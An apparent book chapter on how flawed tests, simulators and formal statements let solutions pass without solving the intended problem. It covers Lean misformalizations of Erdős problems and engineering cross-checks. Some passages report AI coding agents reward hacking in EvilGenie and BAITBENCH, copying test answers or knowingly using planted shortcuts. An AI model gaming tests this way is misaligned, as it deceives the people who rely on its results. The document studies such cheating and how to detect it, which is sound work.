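An AI system can read thousands of programs without tiring, so it might notice what people overlook. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave AI coding agents 154 difficult programming problems in a setting that made cheating easy. An agent could, for example, open the file of test cases and copy the expected answers into its program. The researchers held back some tests and asked language models to judge the finished code.

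For three problems, an agent's program passed every test, including the hidden ones, by using a rule of thumb that fit the poorly chosen test cases but did not solve the problem in general. For example, a program might always return 0 for large inputs if 0 is usually correct. More tests of the same kind could have missed this, but it is visible in the code. On problems with sound tests, several of the language models made at most one error each when judging whether a program had cheated. However, the sample included only 12 genuine cases of cheating, and people did not review every program that the automated methods had passed.

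Nine of the 154 problems were faulty. Some had several correct answers, but the tests accepted only one, and others had test cases that broke the problem's rules. The judges made more mistakes on these problems, although there were far fewer programs to judge. GPT-5 flagged two honest programs as cheating and missed two cheats, though Gabor and colleagues consider nearly all of its disputed verdicts defensible. When a test accepts only one arbitrary answer out of many, cheating is hard to define, because an honest program will almost certainly fail.

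Cheating was a clue to these faults. Three commercial agents copied test answers into their programs in 9 of 27 attempts at the faulty problems, but in only 4 of 435 attempts at the others. GPT-5 had already identified seven of the nine faulty problems without needing any solutions. People found the other two while reviewing the agents' work, which is direct evidence that studying solutions can expose misposed problems. Including those two problems makes the comparison look somewhat stronger than it is, because reviewers concentrated on suspicious programs and so were more likely to discover a faulty problem if an agent had cheated on it.

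An agent can also understand a flaw and use it anyway. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven AI agents prediction tasks with planted shortcuts. In one task, each record came from a source e, such as a particular user, and the value to predict was

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

The features x contain no information about the offset bₑ. Since the same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, an agent could estimate each offset by averaging that source's earlier values. This method does not work for new sources, which made up a hidden test. Across all the tasks, AI judges classified 57.1 percent of the runs as cheating. The judges could see the hidden test scores, so their success is not evidence that reading the code would have been enough to detect the cheating.

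In the runs that both judges classified as cheating, six of the seven agents showed that they recognized the problem in 88.4 to 100 percent of cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9 percent of its cases. Adding an explicit rule against such shortcuts lowered the overall cheating rate by only about 6 points. In a further trial, agents cheated in 40 of 71 runs when they had to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it, and in 35 of 63 runs when they did not. An agent's written reasoning could still alert a human reader, but recognizing the problem did not stop the agents from cheating in these runs.

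*AuditBench* (2026) tested an investigator agent on 56 language models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviors. Tools that examine a model's internal workings sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only questioned the model from outside, especially when other models wrote a wide variety of prompts for it. Some tools that worked well on their own did not improve the agent's results. Finding a hidden behavior differs from finding a flaw in a problem, but both depend on trying a case that exposes it.

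### What the reader of a solution has to know

In each successful discovery, someone found a particular condition that the answer depended on and knew that it shouldn't matter, or should matter in the opposite way. Changing that condition then tests the dependence, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag onto the Ferrari. The apartment-hunters also knew what their model depended on, but many did not connect that knowledge with the case where the model went wrong.

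Recognizing that a dependence is wrong requires knowing the intended goal. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) points out that the original pneumonia model suits health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they usually receive, so a lower predicted risk for asthmatics is correct. A doctor deciding who can safely stay at home needs the repaired model. Both could understand the same 56 graphs equally well, but only the doctor should object to the one for asthma.

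They would also need to know how the data came about. The pneumonia curve for age has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first may reflect retirement, which could change people's activity, insurance or willingness to see a doctor. They are less sure about the second. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, in which case the model has another fault like the one with asthma, or the jump may be an accident of the sample. The graph shows exactly what the model does at 86, but only more data or someone who knows how those patients were treated could settle whether the model should keep that jump.

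## Can a machine-checked proof answer the wrong question?

Deciding whether the pneumonia model should keep its jump at age 86 takes medical judgment, but a proof assistant such as Lean can settle mechanically whether a mathematical conclusion follows from its assumptions. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step against the definitions, the earlier steps and a few basic axioms. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the statement is a theorem, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

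This guarantee covers only the formal statement. The intended statement is usually a sentence in a paper, and the kernel cannot compare the two. A person has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses to decide whether it matches the intended one. That is usually far less reading than the proof, but it is easy to get wrong because some familiar symbols have unfamiliar meanings in Lean.

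### Small traps

The simplest faulty statement has assumptions that can't all be true. Lean accepts a proof of

for every whole number n, if n > 5 and n < 3, then 2 + 2 = 5

The two assumptions together imply 5 < 3, and in standard logic any statement follows from a falsehood. The theorem is correct but useless because no number meets its conditions.

A definition can contain a contradiction that its author didn't notice. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about a public collection of Lean problems started by Google DeepMind, gives an example. A contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + x + 5, and required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every i. In Lean, every polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, and all those above its degree are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial fit the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials would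 have been trivially provable. The corrected definition requires only the coefficients up to the degree to be odd.

Division by zero causes a different problem. Mathematicians leave 1/0 undefined, but division in Lean must return a value for every input, and 1/0 returns 0. This creates no contradiction, because the rule (a/b) · b = a is a theorem only when b is not zero. But it does change which statements are true. For example, the claim that some whole number n makes 1/n smaller than every positive number is false in ordinary mathematics but true in Lean, where n = 0 satisfies it.

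Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who writes a − b = 0 to mean that a and b are equal has also allowed every case in which a is smaller than b.

Infinite sums have a similar convention. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges, growing without bound, but Lean assigns it the value 0, so one can prove in Lean that it is at most 2. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, ran into this when their AI agents translated recent papers into Lean. One paper solved a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős about an upper bound on certain infinite sums. The first formal version of that bound held even for sums that diverge, so the agents had to add convergence as a condition. Zhang and colleagues point out that a human reader charitably assumes that the sum converges.

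### A catalog of 291 faults

*Formal Conjectures* describes 7,559 formal statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems and 2,923 are solved ones. The other 2,994 are supporting statements, such as textbook results and tests of definitions. Many of the problems come from a website on which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogs and numbers the questions Erdős left behind. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in the collection, and the paper sorts them into six types at three levels:

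| Level | Type | Cases | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | Lean parses the formula differently from how its writer meant it |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | Lean's numbers, operations or objects behave unexpectedly |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | The formal version changes the claim, for example by dropping a condition |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 | The source omits something that experts take for granted |
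| Source | Reporting | 15 | The problem changed as people repeated it in print |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 | The original problem was not what its author meant |

About 87 percent of the faults arose in translation. In one syntactic error, a misplaced bracket changed the question from whether a ratio of whole numbers grows without limit to whether the ratio is ever infinite, which is impossible. A semantic error involved groups of polynomial growth, in which the number of elements within n steps of the start is at most C · nᵈ. The contributor also applied this bound at n = 0, where it equals zero for any positive d. The starting point is always within zero steps, so even the points of an ordinary grid no longer qualified. In a case of misrepresentation, the original question was whether some graph with a certain property exists, but the formal version required one on every possible set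 of points.

These are slips by the person writing the Lean code, and another Lean expert can often correct them without knowing much about the subject. Errors at the other two levels are harder to fix. In one problem, the British mathematician Ben Green considers two sets A and B of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members. He asks whether adding a member of A to a member of B must give a composite number (a product of two smaller whole numbers) for at least one pair. Green meant this for large N, but the formal version covered every N. With N = 1, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the answer is immediately no.

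Erdős Problem 918 became trivial when the words "at most" were left out. The problem concerns coloring infinite graphs so that linked points have different colors. ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers, and ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the next two infinite sizes. The problem asks for a graph that has ℵ₂ points and needs ℵ₂ colors, although every part of it with ℵ₁ points needs at most ℵ₀. Erdős and András Hajnal wrote "at most" in 1968, but Erdős omitted it a year later. Each such part must then need exactly ℵ₀ colors, and a short argument shows that no such graph exists. If a part with ℵ₁ points is colored with ℵ₀ colors, some color must cover ℵ₁ of the points, since otherwise there would be only ℵ₀ points in total. No two of these points are linked, so they form a part with ℵ₁ points that needs only one color, which breaks the condition. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, an AI system that searches for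 Lean proofs, found a trivial solution to a draft of the formal problem. Readers of Bloom's website had already found another for a looser reading. People cleared up the ambiguity only after these solutions were found.

*OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection of open problems, dropped Vaught's conjecture for a related reason. The version it had copied rules out certain values between ℵ₀ and the number of points on a line. Under the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute, no such values exist, so the copied version follows immediately.

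### The missing conditions in Problem 978

Formalizing a problem sometimes exposes gaps in its ordinary wording. Erdős Problem 978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k that has integer coefficients and doesn't factor into simpler polynomials. A number is r-power-free if no prime raised to the power r divides it. The original question was "Are there infinitely many n for which f(n) is (k-2)-power-free?"

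If k = 3, the condition is that no prime divides f(n), so f(n) would have to be 1 or −1. A polynomial takes those values only finitely often, and the answer is no for an uninteresting reason. Higher degrees have exceptions too. Take

f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8

which has degree 5 and doesn't factor. Five consecutive whole numbers always include two consecutive even ones, one of which is a multiple of 4, so their product is a multiple of 8. Every value of f is then a multiple of 2³, starting with 8, 128 and 728, and none is 3-power-free.

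The problem's wording on the website changed after several attempts to write the problem in Lean. It now requires that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that for every prime p some value f(n) is not divisible by p^(k−2). The last condition excludes the example above. Lakatos found hidden conditions by going through a proof, but here stating the problem precisely was enough to reveal the missing ones.

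### Proofs as a test of the question

People who know both Lean and the subject review each new statement in the Google DeepMind collection. Contributors also test new definitions by proving simple facts about them, and these tests and supporting lemmas make up 36.4 percent of the collection. An attempt to prove that 3x² + x + 5 has only odd coefficients would have failed under the first definition and exposed the mistake.

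The maintainers also periodically run AlphaProof on the whole collection. It tries to prove or disprove each statement, and people inspect whatever it finds. According to *Formal Conjectures*, these inspections mainly reveal misformalizations. Feldt had been suspicious of his aircraft brakes for a similar reason, since instant success on a hard problem suggests that the problem is easier than intended.

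A hypothetical example shows why most early proofs would be of faulty statements. Suppose 30 of 1,000 open problems have a fault that makes them easy, and an AI system proves 90 percent of those but only 0.2 percent of the faithful ones. About 27 of its 29 proofs would be of faulty statements. A stronger system that proves the same 27, plus 5 percent of the faithful ones, would produce about 75 proofs, only a little over a third of them of faulty statements. A surprising proof would then be a weaker sign that the statement is faulty.

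Proof runs can also miss faults, because an error tends to produce a quick proof or disproof only if it makes the problem easier or false. The maintainers later audited a fixed set of 100 statements, half of them solved research problems and the rest mostly tests and lemmas. At least 14 did not match their sources. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning but were still at least as hard as intended, four were unprovable as written, and three were weaker than intended. Ten runs of AlphaProof on the set had produced no disproofs, even of the four unprovable statements. The paper doesn't report how many of the 291 corrected faults were found through AI proofs and how many through ordinary review.

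Problems that ask for an answer have a further loophole. If the question is "What is the smallest n with property P?", a solver could answer "the smallest n with property P" and prove that this is correct. Lean would accept the proof, but somebody has to judge whether the answer is informative. The form of the answer can also change how the question is interpreted. If a problem asks for the value of 1/2 × 2 without specifying the kind of number, Lean accepts 1 as a fraction but also 0 as a whole number, because whole-number division rounds 1/2 down to 0. The collection now fixes the kind of number in advance.

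### Problem 707 and the number zero

Boris Alexeev has dealt with both a harmless and a dangerous fault in this collection. The harmless one was an unintended extra assumption in the formal statement of Erdős Problem 124, which he proved with Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean-based AI system. An extra assumption normally makes a theorem weaker, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so the result also held without it.

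Problem 707 was more serious. A *Sidon set* is a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. A *perfect difference set* modulo v is a set whose differences, counted around a circle of v numbers, produce every value from 1 to v − 1 exactly once. The set {1, 2, 4} is one for v = 7, because its differences are 1, 2, 3 and, going the other way around the circle, 6, 5 and 4. Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set is contained in a perfect difference set for some v, and offered $1,000 for a proof or disproof.

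Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, showed that Erdős was wrong, because the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} can't be enlarged in this way. While writing up the result, they learned that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, almost thirty years before Erdős first posed the problem. They wondered why nobody had noticed, and whether Hall's argument had a flaw or the problem had a missing condition. To be sure, they had ChatGPT write a Lean proof of both counterexamples.

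The collection already contained a formal version of the conjecture that didn't restrict v, so it accidentally allowed v = 0. Modulo v, two numbers are equal if they differ by a multiple of v. The only multiple of 0 is 0, so modulo 0 different numbers are never equal, and the perfect difference set can be infinite. The conjecture is then true and fairly easy to prove. Whenever a difference d is missing, one adds two numbers x and x + d, chosen so that they don't repeat any difference already present. Only finitely many choices of x cause a repeat, so a suitable x always exists.

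A correct proof of the faulty statement would therefore have seemed to give the opposite of the true answer to a $1,000 problem. The error protected against only one mistake, since the faulty statement was true and Lean could never have accepted a disproof of it. Alexeev and Mixon added the condition that v is not zero.

They also proved two simple facts to check their definitions, one of which was that every perfect difference set is a Sidon set. These checks are useful, but they would not have caught the original error, because both facts remain true when v = 0, so someone had to think about that case. The part a person had to read, the statement and its two main definitions, takes up less than a page. The complete file has more than 6,000 lines, nearly all written by ChatGPT.

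### Which version of Problem 728?

With Problem 707, people agreed on the question and could see that the formal version differed. With Problem 728, they first had to decide what Erdős had meant. The problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that

a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!

where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. The aim is to make the gap a + b − n larger than a multiple of log n.

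The problem as stated on the website had an easy solution, which is to set b = n. The gap is then a, both sides equal a! · n!, and a can be as large as one likes. The collection's first formal version required a and b to be larger than some fraction of n but set no upper limit, so it allowed this solution whenever the fraction was below 1. *Formal Conjectures* classes only this case as a mathematical error in the source. The corrected version also caps the gap at a larger multiple of log n.

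*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof by Aristotle on January 4, 2026. The proof followed an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. It settled one version of the ambiguous problem, but nobody was certain that this was the intended version. Participants in the website's forum discussed the wording and decided to treat the proof as a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they now regarded as the real problem. Aristotle completed a formal proof of that version on January 6.

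For any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and ½, the second theorem gives infinitely many solutions in which the gap lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, and both a and b lie between εn and (1 − ε)n. The upper limit on b excludes the easy choice b = n.

Sothanaphan presents this as the first Erdős problem that an AI system fully solved on its own, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls it a minor problem that yielded to known methods. Both judgments concern the second proof. Lean had also accepted the first, and nobody disputed its logic. That first proof made people ask exactly what the problem was, but they could answer by comparing statements, without following the proof. They could not ask Erdős, who died in 1996, so they also had to rely on mathematical taste and the surrounding literature.

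### Sound answers to misread questions

An AI system that works in ordinary language can also misread a problem, and then there is no formal statement to inspect. Feng and colleagues (2026) used a system based on Google's Gemini to attempt Erdős problems. Zhang and colleagues report that of 200 candidate solutions that received a verdict, only 13 (6.5 percent) were "meaningfully correct".

The word "meaningfully" excludes proofs that are logically sound but answer a question nobody meant to ask. The 6.5 percent figure doesn't show how many of the other 187 were of that kind and how many were simply wrong. The difference matters because a proof assistant would reject a wrong proof, but it would accept a sound answer to a misread question if the formal statement contained the same misreading.

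*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that an AI screened 700 problems the website listed as open, and human experts classed 13 of them as addressed. Five had apparently new solutions, and for the other eight the AI had found a solution already in print. The paper warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the figure combines proofs with literature searches and because nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

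### The gap that Aristotle repaired

Unlike the earlier cases, where a sound proof answered a flawed question, Erdős Problem 650 had a clear question but a proof that the people involved misunderstood. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples*, van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026) take any m positive whole numbers and any interval twice as long as the largest of them, and ask how many of the numbers can always be paired with different multiples inside the interval. For m of at least 4, the answer is 2√m, rounded up, so six of any nine numbers can always be paired.

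GPT-5.4 Pro proposed the strategy. To show that any group S of the numbers has enough multiples, split the interval into two halves. Give each number a in S its last multiple u in the first half and the next one, u + a, in the second. The difference between the two is a, so no two numbers receive the same pair. If S has p multiples in the first half and q in the second, there are at most pq pairs, and so

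|S| ≤ pq ≤ ((p + q)/2)²

S therefore has at least 2√|S| multiples, and a standard theorem on matchings does the rest.

The draft's argument failed when the interval began exactly at a multiple of the largest number. In that case the draft used a different rule for choosing pairs, which could give two numbers the same pair. Aristotle still produced a complete Lean proof from the draft. Van Doorn and his coauthors noticed the gap only afterward, when they looked at the draft more closely, and it worried and confused them because Lean had already accepted the proof. When they translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, they saw that Aristotle had changed the rule. The new rule divided the numbers into three types, with pairs that differ by a, 2a or 4a, and the conditions on each type kept the pairs from coinciding.

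Lean had verified the formal proof before anyone could correctly explain why the theorem was true. The draft explained that proof incorrectly. Van Doorn and colleagues based the final, human-written proof on Aristotle's rule and cut its length by about half.

### OpenAI's mathematics

The same kind of mismatch appeared in a far more prominent result. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a $1 million prize. The problem is whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. Its official description lists four alternative statements, and OpenAI claimed to have proved two of them, both for fluids under an external force.

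*Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean proof used the collection's existing statement rather than one written by OpenAI, and changed only technical details such as notation. This is a safeguard, because people who write both the statement and the proof can shape the statement, even unintentionally, to fit what they can prove. But it is incomplete, since the faulty version of Problem 707 came from the same collection.

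A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the formal check supports the theorem but not the written argument that mathematicians have been trying to follow.

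On October 6, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean formalization. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated one argument and the two that relied on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims and assumptions. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

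Lean would have caught a sign error that broke a proof, but it could have missed a wrong claim or a missing assumption if the formal statement contained the same mistake. The reported corrections were to the manuscripts, so they don't show whether the formal statements express what they are supposed to. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* notes that mathematicians still need to examine the assumptions and significance of formally verified results.

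For some of the manuscripts, there may be no human intention to compare a formal statement with. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that certain questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect that the model posed those problems itself, and OpenAI did not comment. People could compare the formal versions of Problems 707 and 728 with Erdős's writings and with discussions among those who knew his work. If a model wrote the question, the manuscript and the formal statement, a reader can still check whether the manuscript and the formal statement agree, but may have no way to check whether they match what a person meant to ask.

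### Bugs in the checker

All of this assumes that the kernel works correctly. If it has a bug, it might accept a proof of a false statement, even if people formalized the statement as they intended. Lean has had at least one exploitable bug of this kind, which has since been fixed. The maintainers of the Google DeepMind collection still regard kernel checking as the most rigorous standard available.

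They also forbid proofs from using axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones or containing "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. A solver could also keep a statement's text but redefine a symbol in it, so that the kernel accepts a proof of something else. To guard against this, the maintainers use separate programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, and inspect newly found solutions by hand.

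## Would stricter checks have caught these flaws?

The programs that protect Lean against altered statements work even if nobody understands the proof. Engineers have comparable checks for circuits, simulations and software. Some of these checks would have rejected a misleading solution that nobody understood, but others would have accepted nearly all the misleading solutions.

### Running the evaluator again

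The easiest check is to score the winner again with the original evaluator. Part of a winner's score usually comes from favorable noise, and the noise will be different in a new measurement. Whitley's team rescored an oscillator that had a perfect score and found that it did not hold its frequency.

Repetition would also have helped with Charles Ofria's self-copying programs, some of which performed a speed-boosting task only part of the time and so looked slow in the test. Suppose a mutant performs the task with probability p each time and has to look slow in k separate tests. The chance that it passes them all and then runs fast is

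p(1 − p)ᵏ, which is largest at p = 1/(k + 1)

Increasing the number of tests from one to ten cuts the share of the best-adapted mutants that get through from a quarter to 3.5 percent, but it also lowers the most successful probability of performing the task, p, from 1/2 to 1/11. The population could therefore respond by performing the task less often instead of giving it up.

A rerun can't expose a fault that affects every measurement in the same way. Dantzig's table would still have listed vinegar as containing no water, and the program that deleted the answer files would have deleted them again.

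### Other rooms and other chips

Changing the physical conditions would have exposed most of the strange circuits. If a circuit fails on a fraction f of all chips, the chance that it fails on at least one of n random chips is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With ten chips, roughly the number Thompson planned to use, that chance is 97 percent for a circuit that fails on 30 percent of chips, but only 65 percent for one that fails on 10 percent.

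Tech Briefs describes an AND gate that researchers evolved at 27°C. An AND gate's output should be high only when both inputs are high, but this one gave a spurious response that grew as the temperature rose to 180°C. The researchers evolved another gate for 180°C and proposed covering a wide temperature range with several circuits, each responsible for a small part of it. Each circuit's specification would then include the narrow range in which it has to work.

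Moving a test to another place can change conditions that nobody has listed. If Layzell had moved his evolved radios to a building without computers, they would have lost their signal, whether or not he suspected radio waves. But the move wouldn't have revealed that his NOT gate drew current through the oscilloscope, because he would probably have brought an oscilloscope to test it.

Software, too, may work well only under certain conditions. Before their final method for compressing a language model's stored context, Poudel and colleagues evolved a policy that scored 85.5 when it discarded 12 percent of the tokens. When they tried it at other compression levels, it fell about 20 points behind existing methods at 25 percent and about 40 points behind at 83 percent. The researchers could see the problem without reading the policy, and they changed both the compression level and the information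 available to later policies.

These tests depend on sampling conditions that resemble actual use and on measuring success correctly. Testing Krcah's top-heavy pole under realistic conditions would not have exposed the flaw in the measure, because the pole would still have fallen over and its foot would still have swung up into the air.

### A second simulator

If a design scores well because of an error in one simulator, it should do worse in another simulator without that error. Engineers need to run only the best-scoring designs through the second simulator, so it can be slower and more accurate. This check would probably have caught the twitching swimmers, the vibrating robots and the aircraft brakes. For the checkerboard structures, a calculation with eight- or nine-node elements could have served as the second simulator.

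Comparing two simulators can expose a fault only if they don't share it. Feldt had ported his aircraft simulator from C to Java, and comparing the versions might have revealed a difference in how they handled impossible numbers. If both versions left out the stretch of the tape, the comparison would not have revealed that omission.

A disagreement between two tests also doesn't show which one is wrong. Thompson's tone circuit worked on the chip but failed in simulation because it depended on something missing from the simulation. An engineer who trusted the simulation would have concluded that the circuit didn't work.

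In the same way, two people can write the specification separately, and someone can compare the results. If only one of two formal versions of Erdős Problem 707 allowed v = 0, for example, an attempt to prove them equivalent would fail at that value. If both writers had forgotten to exclude zero, the comparison would not reveal the mistake. The value of a second specification therefore depends on how often people working separately make the same mistake.

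### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

The best-known evidence comes from *N-version programming*, in which separate teams each write a program for the same task and the system uses the majority's answer. The method works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested for this independence in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

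Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same document, which an earlier project had helped debug, and could not discuss the task with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

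The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If pᵢ is the failure rate of program i, independence predicts that the chance of a joint failure is

1 − Πᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − Σᵢ pᵢ Πⱼ≠ᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

The middle term is the chance that no program fails, and the last is the chance that exactly one does. With the measured failure rates, the formula predicts about 126 joint failures. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

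Some of the mistakes were easy for more than one programmer to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the cosine barely changes when the angle is near zero. An angle of 0.001 radians has a cosine of 0.9999995, which a comparison with limited precision may treat as 1. More than one programmer also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

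Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and its organizers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had claimed only that independence failed for this application, not that voting was useless.

The evidence on second specifications is indirect, because all 27 programmers worked from the same document. But people with different backgrounds can share a misconception about angles, so two people who describe the same goal can presumably share an omission. Dantzig's doctor, for example, thought a limit on salt was unnecessary. Knight and Leveson mention a project in which two independently written formal specifications did reveal faults before anyone wrote the programs. In another project, one person wrote all three specifications, so they differed only in language.

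In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

The main shared mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them all.

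Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote, when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Their figures are consistent with about 18 programs sharing a fault that affects roughly 419 cases. A vote fails on those cases whenever at least two of its three programs have the fault, which would explain nearly all the remaining failures.

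The repeat, which compared more solutions forty years later, also exposed an ambiguity in the specification. For some conditions, a programmer could use either the angle inside three points or the complementary angle outside them. Because the comparison function had limited precision, the two methods gave different answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson had thought that none of the shared faults they found came from the specification.

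### Tests that the search never uses

Developers can keep some test cases out of the search and run the finished solution on them. This works well against memorized answers, such as the table of stored compiler outputs in the SpecBench experiment.

Held-out cases don't help when they share a fault with the visible ones. The sorting program that always returned an empty list would have passed any number of new tests that checked only whether the output was in order. The networks that alternated between eating and refusing would have passed on new sequences that also alternated. The pneumonia model's high score on held-out patients was misleading for the same reason. A check also becomes less reliable when people use it repeatedly to select solutions, because the selection increasingly favors solutions that happen to pass it.

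### Conservation laws and size limits

Some limits follow from physics and apply to every design. Sims's swimmers had no engine except their simulated muscles, and there was no gravity in the water. Their energy at the end of a run therefore had to satisfy

E(end) ≤ E(start) + work done by the muscles

A program can calculate both sides of the energy balance without an explanation of how the creature swims. This check would have rejected creatures that got free energy from twitching. Similar accounting would have caught the collision bug that threw creatures into the air, the vibrating robots, and the aircraft that stopped with no force on the cable.

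The limit needs some tolerance because simulations make errors even when no optimizer is exploiting them. In the earlier example of a spring simulated with Euler's method, a slow oscillation of one radian per second gains about 10 percent in energy over ten seconds. A check that allows this error also lets an optimizer gain that much energy without a physical source.

A check based on a correct physical law may also be too weak to expose a flaw. The creatures that fell over instead of walking would pass a check for conservation of energy, because they only turned height into motion. A checkerboard appears exactly half as stiff as solid material, so it would barely pass a check that half the material provides at most half the stiffness.

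Plausibility limits are less general but often more direct. A maximum thickness would have excluded the 20-meter lens, and a minimum distance between atoms would have excluded the carbon molecule with every atom at one point. To set such a limit, someone must think of the relevant quantity and know its reasonable range. Limits can also exclude surprising solutions that work, such as Hodjat's multiplexer programs, which seemed to have too few rules but passed every possible test.

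### Exact arithmetic

Computers normally store numbers with a limited number of digits, so small rounding errors can accumulate or decide a close comparison. Calculating with fractions of whole numbers avoids these errors. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) used such fractions in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* to confirm an improvement of only 0.000162.

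The result concerns how fast computers can multiply large square tables of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying two n by n matrices by the method taught in school takes about n³ steps. The best possible exponent, ω, is unknown, but mathematicians had shown that it is below 2.371339. A theorem published in 2025 by Alman and colleagues turns the search for a lower limit into an optimization problem. In the version Dupont and colleagues used, any valid set of values that satisfies

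E + M · Ω ≥ 8 log₂ 7

proves that ω is at most Ω. The quantities E and M depend on nearly seven million numbers, which an optimization program adjusts to make Ω as small as possible. AlphaEvolve helped to improve that program, and the final limit was 2.371177.

Dupont and colleagues then ran a separate verification. They rounded the seven million numbers to fractions, made sure they still met the constraints, and recalculated everything else exactly. Logarithms are usually not fractions, so they replaced each with a fraction that was slightly too high or too low, whichever made the inequality harder to satisfy. For example, log₂ 7 is about 2.807355. If a larger value makes the inequality harder to satisfy and it still holds with 2.8074, it also holds with the true value.

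One part of the formula is the maximum entropy over many probability distributions, which the computer can't calculate directly. Dupont and colleagues proved that if a candidate distribution with entropy H comes within a measured error ε of meeting certain conditions, the true maximum lies between H and H + 2ε. They could safely use the upper value, because a higher maximum can only make E smaller.

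This rules out rounding as the source of the improvement. It still depends on the 2025 theorem being correct and the verification program containing the right formulas, since a wrongly copied formula would also give an exact result.

Exact arithmetic would also have caught the fault in the aircraft brakes, because the enormous force would have stayed enormous and exceeded the 360 kN limit. Exact arithmetic would have rejected the tiny pentagon in the polygon problem, too. However, exact equality can be awkward to test with fractions. For instance, no equilateral triangle has corners whose coordinates are all fractions, so rounding a correct triangle's coordinates to fractions would make it fail.

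Most simulator errors don't come from rounding. Euler's method would have given the swimmers free energy even with exact arithmetic.

### Deliberately wrong answers

Some checks test the specification instead of the solution. A *vacuity test* checks whether anything meets a statement's conditions. For a theorem of the form "for every x, if A(x) then B(x)", the tester looks for at least one x that satisfies A. This would have exposed the faulty definition of polynomials with only odd coefficients, because no polynomial met it. It would not have caught the flaw in Problem 707, which is that the statement allows v = 0, because many sets meet that problem's conditions.

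Known results make stronger tests. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of Hadamard matrices, square tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The conjecture is that one exists for every size 4k. A contributor can state the conjecture along with the solved cases, up to k = 166, and the first open case, k = 167. If a proof assistant then accepted a disproof of a solved case, the definition would probably be wrong.

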